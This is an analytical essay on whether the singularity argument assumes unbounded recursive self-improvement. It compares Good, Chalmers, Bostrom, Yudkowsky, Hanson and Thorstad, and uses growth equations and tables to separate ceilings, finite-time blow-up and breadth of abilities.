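# Whether the Singularity Argument Needs Unbounded Self-Improvement

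## What the singularity argument says, and three things "unbounded" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines take over the work of designing better machines, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) gets so far ahead of people that they can no longer follow or predict it. The idea rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which gains in AI ability raise the rate or quality of later gains, with or without human involvement. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this process makes AI progress speed up sharply. Critics often reply that real feedback processes die out, so an argument that assumes endless amplification must fail. Whether the singularity argument assumes this depends partly on what "unbounded" means, because writers have used it and related words for several different claims.

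### Good's argument and its successors

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

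One better machine leads to an explosion only if the improvement repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this repetition implicit in Good's passage. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before. Good nearly states this in his abstract, where he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. But in the famous passage, he gave no figures for how much better each machine would be, how long it would take to build, or how many times the step could repeat.

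Good's earlier writings clarify a little what he had in mind. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) already described a machine designing "an even better machine" and an "explosion" at that point. In a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Growth could be explosive in this historical sense and still stop.

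In the 1962 essay, Good also considered a possible ceiling on machines, which might translate, compose and retrieve information at great speed but produce work that looks uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. That ceiling would be at or below the level of human talent, and he left open whether there is one far above it. In another note he considered that a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as firms and countries can, though he found other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable.

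In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added that each new round of more intelligent entities could arrive "on a still-shorter time scale", and that people would reach a point "where our models must be discarded". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the loop from AI to technology in general, where each method grows exponentially until it "exhausts its potential" and another replaces it. Good's paragraph remained the core of the argument, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later built longer arguments on it.

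### Feedback, gain and saturation

The mechanism is *positive feedback*, in which output comes back as input and pushes in the same direction as before. This happens when a microphone stands too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the loudspeaker plays it amplified, and the microphone picks up the louder result. The *gain* is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the sound. With a gain of 0.9, each echo is fainter than the last, and after fifty trips about half a percent of the original is left. With a gain of 1.1, fifty trips make the sound about 117 times as strong. Ord, who uses the same example, puts the microphone 30 metres away, so each trip takes about a tenth of a second and fifty trips take about five seconds.

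The howl then stops getting louder. An amplifier can deliver only so much power, and as the sound nears that limit each trip adds less, until the gain has dropped to 1 and the volume holds steady. Engineers call this slowing near a limit *saturation*. The gain and the time per trip (the *generation time*) determine how fast the sound gets louder, while the amplifier's power determines its final volume. Knowing that the loop will saturate is therefore not enough to predict whether the sound will level off at a quiet hum or at a volume that damages hearing.

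### The growth equation

For AI, the usual mathematical version of the loop is a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is ability, however one measures it, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the time scale. The *returns exponent* r gives the strength of the feedback. When A rises by one percent, dA/dt rises by about r percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

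*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sorts growth into the same three regimes. It describes the regime below 1 as "fizzling out" and the one at exactly 1 as a knife-edge. Above 1 is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant.

With k = 1 and A starting at 1, the equation has simple solutions:

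| Returns exponent r | Solution | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 0.99 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | 100 | none: A reaches infinity at t = 1 |

When r = 2, infinite growth fits into one unit of time because each doubling of A quadruples the speed of progress, so the next doubling takes half as long. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 1.

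For every r above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that the same expression is an upper bound on the date whenever growth is at least as fast as in the equation. The formula gives 1 for r = 2 and 10 for r = 1.1. With r = 1.1, however, A has reached only 2.57 at t = 0.9, against 2.46 for the plain exponential. Early on, it can be nearly impossible to tell from a process's level whether it is heading for infinity.

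An r below 1 does not imply a ceiling either. "Fizzling out" describes the percentage growth rate, which falls towards zero while the level keeps rising without limit. With r = 0.5, A passes 2,600 by t = 100.

To get a ceiling, one has to change the equation. The standard choice is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches M, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero, which gives an S-shaped curve. If k = 1, M = 100 and A starts at 1, then A is 2.4 at t = 0.9, about the same as the exponential. By t = 5, A has reached 60, while the exponential would have reached 148. By t = 10, A is 99.6 and has almost stopped growing.

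World population is a well-known example of growth that bends in this way. David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a famous 1960 model extended the accelerating curve to an infinite population by 2026. He also cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

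The explosive equation can have a ceiling too. If we set r = 2 and multiply the right-hand side by the same bracket with M = 1,000, A passes 500 at about t = 1.005, compared with t = 0.998 without the ceiling. The ceiling barely changes the timing up to that height, but it stops the growth soon afterwards.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

Discussions of self-improvement use "unbounded" loosely. For example, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) classify self-improvement as "strong" when it improves the ability to improve, and say that this starts a "potentially unbounded feedback loop". The phrase could express any of three claims.

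"Unbounded" can mean that there is **no ceiling on the level**, so ability eventually passes any given level. All three rows of the table above have this property, including the slow one, but the logistic curve does not. This sets no deadline, so a process could be unbounded in this sense and still take a million years over each step.

**Infinity in finite time.** Ability passes every finite level before some fixed date. This is called a *finite-time singularity*, and in the power-law equation it requires r above 1. Jafari and colleagues reserve the word "singularity" for a blow-up at a finite date, and don't use it for growth that approaches infinity only as time does. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" this way too. Their definition requires far more than the unprecedented speed that Good had in mind, so a proof that no such explosion can occur would not rule out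 his version.

Kurzweil rejected the literal reading. Growth rates "remain finite", he wrote in 2001, "albeit extraordinarily large". When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised him on this point, Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer has trouble seeing past, and not to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone who works with the explosive equations expects the real quantity to become infinite. He says modellers claim that the curve fits a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative, and that they expect it to stop fitting before the critical date.

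**No limit on the range of abilities.** The equation contains a single number, A, and doesn't apply to any skill that A leaves out. Good's machine, by definition, already beats everyone at every intellectual activity before the loop begins, although the loop depends only on its ability to design machines. According to a more guarded editor's note printed with the 1962 essay, some problems might stay intractable even for a very capable machine, and human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields through clues from experience that nobody can translate into machine language. In several recent models, A is narrower and stands for computational efficiency. Ord remarks that these models describe an "efficiency explosion" and that an intelligence explosion still has to be modeled.

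Growth that reaches a finite-time singularity has no ceiling. Exponential growth also has no ceiling, but it never reaches a singularity in finite time. Neither property concerns the range of tasks a system can do, so a chess program could keep getting better at chess forever without learning to write a letter.

Whether growth looks unbounded also depends on the scale used to measure it. When r = 2, A goes to infinity at t = 1. But if the same systems are measured by B = A/(1 + A), which always lies between 0 and 1, B rises smoothly from 0.5 towards 1 and shows no explosion. Anyone who asserts or denies a ceiling therefore has to name the quantity. For example, a test marked in percent cannot go above 100, so we can infer little about the underlying ability from a score that stalls there.

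### Three senses of "local"

Critics and defenders alike describe feedback as "local", and this word too covers several claims.

Feedback may amplify only **over a limited range of ability**. The exponent r could be 2 for a while and then drop below 1 as some input runs short. If r = 2 holds only until A reaches 100, the loop still delivers a hundredfold gain in 0.99 units of time before the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider such shifts likely. They point out that self-sustaining acceleration at one time does not guarantee it for all time, and add that even a local episode "would be notable".

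Feedback may also work **in some domains only**, just as a microphone howls only at the pitch where its gain is highest. AI systems might make real and rapid gains on the tasks that make up AI research, or on the benchmarks for those tasks, without matching gains across the wider range of economically valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability "narrow" and the second "broad".

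When improvement is **relative to the loop's own measure of success**, the curve for A may look excellent even if A no longer tracks the ability that people cared about. A system that revises its essays according to its own marks can raise the marks while the essays stay the same or get worse. Zhang and colleagues report that language models which refine their answers by self-criticism level off after a few rounds, and that without outside evidence of what is correct, their revisions often lower performance.

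Participants in the dispute differ over which of these claims they assert and which they deny, and it is easy to mistake one claim for another. Thorstad, a critic, argues against the claim that general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This claim is demanding about how far the growth must go and how broad it must be, but it would be true even if the growth stopped soon afterwards.

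## The case for an intelligence explosion, and the limits its authors accept

In 2010, Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

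1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the last step. The premises and conclusion hold only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

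### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because some methods are easier to improve than others. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that it produces geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't produce a cleverer brain either. But programmers routinely improve programs and learning algorithms, and Chalmers expects AI either to come from a method that can be improved in this way or to lead to one.

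The third premise is Good's loop. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ, and that every later system can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If δ is a ratio of 1.1, each generation is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. The premise rests on his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

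The argument depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation gains 10 percent, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a case where the gains shrink, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, so that even infinitely many generations would add only about 21 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers answered that the definition of δ already rules out shrinking steps. This is correct, but it leaves open whether each generation will achieve a step of that size.

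Chalmers gives fairly thin reasons for the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. He thinks that, if anything, a 10 percent gain in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs and so to a larger gain next time. But Turing worked when the computer was within reach, so his example is weak evidence about the fortieth improvement in a row, after designers have used up the easier ones. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. In 2012 he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis,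 and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that "intelligence" is a single thing. He argues that a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, will explode if having more of it brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have G. Another capacity H will explode with it if a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. Chalmers considers it a substantive question which capacities are linked in this way, so he doesn't assume that an explosion would cover every ability. He finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

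He also accepts that the process could "run out of steam", as most feedback loops in nature do, because resources such as energy are limited, although he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He lists such shortages among the defeaters, along with disasters, active prevention and the possibility that people or the machines themselves may not want to create successors. He considers this lack of motivation the most likely defeater. Counting shortages as defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but less informative. If a lack of chips or electricity stalled the loop, the conclusion would still be true "absent defeaters", even though there would be no superintelligence.

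Chalmers's text gives some basis for the charge that his argument assumes endless amplification. The key step in the third premise covers every generation, and the formal version concludes that "arbitrarily high values" of G will appear. But Chalmers grants that one might reasonably doubt that proportionality holds "all the way to infinity", and suggests limiting the claim to, say, a hundred generations, as long as that is enough to reach superintelligence. He adds that G need not amplify itself forever. When McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only "small finite extendibility" and that the third does not rely on extending one method, since more intelligent systems would find new ones.

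### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Chalmers's argument counts generations and has little to say about how long each one takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom modelled the speed directly. He divided the effort that goes into improving a system, which he called *optimization power*, by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called *recalcitrance*:

dI/dt = O/R

In the equation dI/dt = O/R, I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimization power, and R is the recalcitrance, or the amount of work needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Ben Hoffman explains in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that a human team does nearly all the work at first, so O is roughly constant. Feedback enters as the system improves and contributes more of the work, until it does far more than the team. If we measure intelligence and optimization power in the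 same units, O is then approximately I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R.

If recalcitrance (R) is constant, growth is exponential. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and progress continues at a steady speed. If R falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = I², the explosive case with a returns exponent of 2. In general, when R varies as I to the power s, the returns exponent r is 1 − s.

An ordinary-looking trend could become an intelligence explosion just because the system starts to do the work of improving itself. Suppose a fixed team with a fixed budget doubles a system's ability, I, every two years. The steady doubling implies that recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of gain, is falling as 1/I. If the system takes over the team's work, so that effort grows in proportion to I, the same recalcitrance makes ability grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity at a finite date.

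But this holds only if the effort behind the trend was constant. Bostrom gives Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. As Hoffman notes, Bostrom also acknowledges that more and more resources seem to have gone into chip development, which may account for the acceleration. Hoffman calls the case for falling recalcitrance "ambiguous".

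The equation neither requires a ceiling nor rules one out. Rising recalcitrance slows growth but does not necessarily stop it. A ceiling at some level M requires recalcitrance to become infinite there. For example, R = 1/(1 − I/M) gives the logistic curve. Bostrom accepted that something like this would happen, noting that the assumptions behind his explosive example would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

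### "Either flatline or blow up"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier argument that doesn't depend on any particular equation in two blog posts of December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*. In the past, he observed, the improver stayed much the same. Natural selection worked on brains at a roughly constant pressure, and brains improved at a steady or slowly accelerating pace. Human brains, also roughly constant, then worked on a growing pool of knowledge, and progress was roughly exponential. But an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the improver. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond, which turns steady growth into exponential growth. If progress is already exponential when the improver stays the same, he argued, it would be odd for the curve to keep its shape once the improver gets better too. The process should "either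 flatline or blow up", because only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" could keep it in between.

One reader called this a false dichotomy, because the interest rate in Yudkowsky's own bond equation can take any value and no special value separates slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while saying that nobody can calculate the curve. Yudkowsky replied that his claim was that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". In his view, human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so a self-improving AI would probably improve either so slowly that it seemed stuck or far too fast for people to follow.

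This is a more modest claim, but it assumes the loop could run at almost any speed. A reader pointed out that human researchers would do the early work, possibly for many years, and that an AI would still rely on the human economy to build its parts. This ties the loop to human timescales at the start, which makes the middle path less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky supposed.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky says that he does not mean an equation that literally goes to infinity after a finite time. He expects physics to limit what finite hardware can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a finite time. But he thinks the prediction stands if these are "very high limits relative to human brains". If intelligence exhausts the easy improvements first, he asks, why should it run out of them at or below the human level and not far above it?

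Yudkowsky also allows for steep diminishing returns. In one of his examples, an AI acquires 10,000 times as much computing power but improves itself only ten times as fast, so its rate of improvement rises as the fourth root of its computing power. He thinks this could still be enough for an intelligence explosion, because each later software improvement would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware.

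Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the strength of the feedback as an open problem. He called it the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve hardware and algorithms. He illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number that one neutron leads to. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

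The pile was controllable because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same value of k can therefore be safe or disastrous depending on the generation time. In a nuclear explosion, k might be about 2.3. The bomb is destructive even though the reaction ends almost at once, when the material blows itself apart.

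Yudkowsky then sketched three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle, with k below 1.** An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 and the second 6.915, and all later rounds together add less than a hundred-thousandth.
- **Combustion, with k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
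- **Explosion, with k well above 1.** One AI rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware, and does so quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky based his case for an explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking did not require exponentially more selection. He added that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence against self-improvement stalling below the human level, but natural selection has produced nothing smarter than humans, so it provides no direct evidence about how hard further gains would be above that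 level.

In the explosion scenario, the quick improvements eventually "run out", but by then the AI can design new molecular machinery and build faster processors, which bring further gains. Yudkowsky's thesis is that an AI could grow in ability on a timescale that seems fast relative to human experience. He also warned against trying to refute this by definition, because a system could invent powerful technology without improving itself in the sense defined. For example, if self-improvement means growth in the complexity of an isolated, deterministic program, measured by the length of its shortest description, then it can be proved to increase only as the logarithm of time, but this does not rule out a real explosion.

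### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about these questions online in late 2008. Hanson thought an AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected different people to invent and improve different technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology helping them to invent others. In the debate, he imagined a company called "UberTool" that plans to improve a set of tools, largely in private, by using them on one another. Hanson doubted that such a closed loop could outpace everyone else.

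In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky attributed the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that this was a fair account of his view. In this scenario, one AI is insignificant compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time AI would improve mainly because the whole world was working on it. Growth could still be extremely fast. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

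The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether the feedback would run inside one project, as Yudkowsky expected, or through the economy as a whole, as Hanson expected. Hoffman shows that the answer may depend on what an AI can buy. In his model, an AI's ability depends on software, which it writes for itself, and hardware, which it has to earn money to buy. If software has exponent α and hardware has exponent β, the AI does best by spending a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money, and growth is explosive when α + β is above 1. Because it has to buy hardware, such an AI is tied to the wider economy even during explosive growth. If projects also share or license their software, competitors can buy both inputs, which makes a single winner unlikely.

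In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson called the conclusion too weak to be significant, because he expected rising IQ scores and cultural development to produce arbitrarily large increases in intelligence anyway. His scepticism therefore did not depend on a limit to intelligence. Chalmers replied that this ignores the timing. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best. He also saw no reason to think that culture could produce the rest within centuries. Chalmers accepted that there are physical limits and cared mostly about how fast intelligence would increase.

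### How much room the argument needs

The growth equation can show how much difference a ceiling would make. The table shows how long A takes to reach a given multiple of its starting level, with k = 1 as before.

| Returns exponent r | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

When r = 2, a ceiling at 100 removes only the last hundredth of the time before A would reach infinity. Bostrom's example of explosive growth is similar. Thorstad reports that intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. A ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would remove about the last three days of that growth.

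The other rows of the table show that a large rise doesn't require an explosive exponent. With r = 1, A reaches 100 after 4.6 units of time, and whether that is alarming depends on whether a unit is a month or a century. Chalmers's conclusion allows for decades, so 49 generations with 10 percent gains would fit even if each took a year. But the proportionality thesis would have to hold through all of them, which is a strong assumption about a large but finite range.

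A ceiling on intelligence would defeat the argument if it were close to the human level. Chalmers doubts that it is, mainly because he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. Yudkowsky makes much the same point when he asks where the easy improvements run out. This is a reasonable ground for expecting that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how far beyond that level a self-improving system could get.

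As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if no algorithm could be much better than ours, machines could run faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and suggests that it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. This argument doesn't depend on improving the quality of thought, but it does require an enormous amount of computation, and a project that has to wait for physical experiments could not speed up as much.

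Some versions of the argument do predict growth without limit. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), an essay he later marked "obsolete", Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of subjective work and that AIs do the work. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the series ends in "Singularity". Chalmers extends the example so that each machine is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and finds that both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. He then says that the laws of physics rule this out, but that speed and intelligence could still be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible.

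Kurzweil also had a physical reason for rejecting literal infinity. Ord reports that in 2003 Kurzweil found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Ord objects that some writers on self-improvement tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still face chaotic systems it could not predict. An actual explosion might stop well below that ideal, and different explosions might stop at different points. Inferring what a superintelligence could do only from the fact that an explosion has occurred therefore requires assuming much more than Chalmers's argument establishes.

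## The case that gains from self-improvement fade

Chalmers and Bostrom both accept that an intelligence explosion would eventually end. Their critics think it would end early or never start, because each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this case at length. He called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. He argues that advocates of the explosion need to provide strong evidence for it and have not yet provided any, though he doesn't argue that it is physically impossible.

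### The hypothesis Thorstad attacks

Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. He disputes only the growth, and grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to cause such a break. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take 20 years. Thorstad therefore thinks most advocates mean something faster, usually *hyperbolic* growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. The growth also has to last until machines are far more intelligent than people. Two of the advocates he cites, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set the minimum at 100 to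 1,000 times the human level.

Thorstad explained in a comment on a forum summary of the paper that the growth has to be "sustained" because a short burst of acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. A reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their fate, and that a few days of explosive growth could be enough. The reader is right that the number of days doesn't matter. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, whether they happen over a week or a century, so the useful question is how many doublings the feedback can drive.

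Others reply that the worry about AI doesn't need a hypothesis this strong. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but rapid, safety-relevant gains as credible. Another reader of the forum summary thought it would matter a great deal if AI supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do, however intelligent each system was.

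If these replies are right, Thorstad could refute the hypothesis he defines and leave much of the practical worry in place. But his definition does fit scenarios that others have described, such as Chalmers's superintelligence, which would be as far above us as we are above mice, and Bostrom's 18-month curve.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. A reader of the summary disputed the low prior, citing a 2020 analysis by David Roodman in which economic growth over the very long run looks hyperbolic, so continued acceleration would not be unusual. Many AI researchers don't find the idea extraordinary either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which their median probability of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence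 was 20 percent. The hypothesis Thorstad examines is more demanding and deserves a lower probability, but not one so low that we can set it aside until overwhelming evidence arrives.

Thorstad's most substantial reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the ones that are easy to catch go first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip designers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed eighteen times as much research effort. He thinks AI researchers would face the same shortage, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

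But the same reader pointed out that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of ability takes 50 percent more work than the one before. With a fixed team, successive doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows. If AI does the research instead, and each doubling of its ability doubles the research it gets done in a year, the doublings take 1 year, 0.75 years, 0.56 years and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, progress would slow even with AI doing all the research.

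Formal models work the same way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ideas get harder to find, but an explosion still occurs if the returns to research are above 1. Thorstad acknowledges that many advocates build diminishing returns into their models. His objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but advocates have to show that increases in research effort would more than offset the rising difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

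Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times faster. Self-improvement similarly depends on slow steps such as mining, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his example only shows a limit on speed. That is much less serious, since AI research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

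Thorstad also cites physical constraints. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Advocates have long acknowledged these limits, so the dispute is about how far away they are. Thorstad accepts that people may find ways around some of them, but he expects growth to slow in the meantime.

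Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

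Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. The self-improvement loop depends on how much more AI research a better system gets done, which neither scale measures.

### One point on a curve

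Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers every generation of machines, but his main evidence for it is the comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this evidence is "local rather than global". It samples the growth rate at only one point, which can't show how growth continues. That point also favours Chalmers, because it comes from the earliest days of computing, when Thorstad grants that proportionality may have held.

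The table shows why we can infer little from the first step. It compares three series of improvements that all begin with a gain of 10 percent. In the first, the gain stays the same. In the second, it shrinks by a fiftieth each generation, and in the third, it halves each generation.

| Ability after | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% ...) | Gain halves (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) |
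|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 generations | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 10 generations | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.21 |
| 50 generations | 117 | 22 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited generations | no limit | about 130 | 1.21 |

Someone who has seen only the first generation can't tell whether ability will end up 21 percent higher or grow forever. After a second generation, they could identify the halving series but could hardly tell the other two apart. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers is therefore sound.

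The middle column is a problem for the critics, however, because its gains fade in every generation, yet its ceiling is about 130 times the starting level. To show that self-improvement would end after modest gains, the critics have to show that the gains fade quickly. Their evidence is also local, since it covers only stretches of particular curves in drug and chip research, and people supplied the effort in both cases. Thorstad can reply that the burden of proof is on the advocates, but that only shows that their case is incomplete, and an explosion could still be fairly likely.

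He also objects that the Turing example conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And the computers Turing designed could not design anything, so they are not an example of a designer producing a better designer.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in some of Bostrom's examples, though he doesn't use the word "local" about them. Bostrom suggests that the first computer emulation of a human brain might improve quickly as engineers simplified it, and that an AI might learn a lot from the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts both and asks why the gains should continue. He dismisses other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence, as hopes without evidence.

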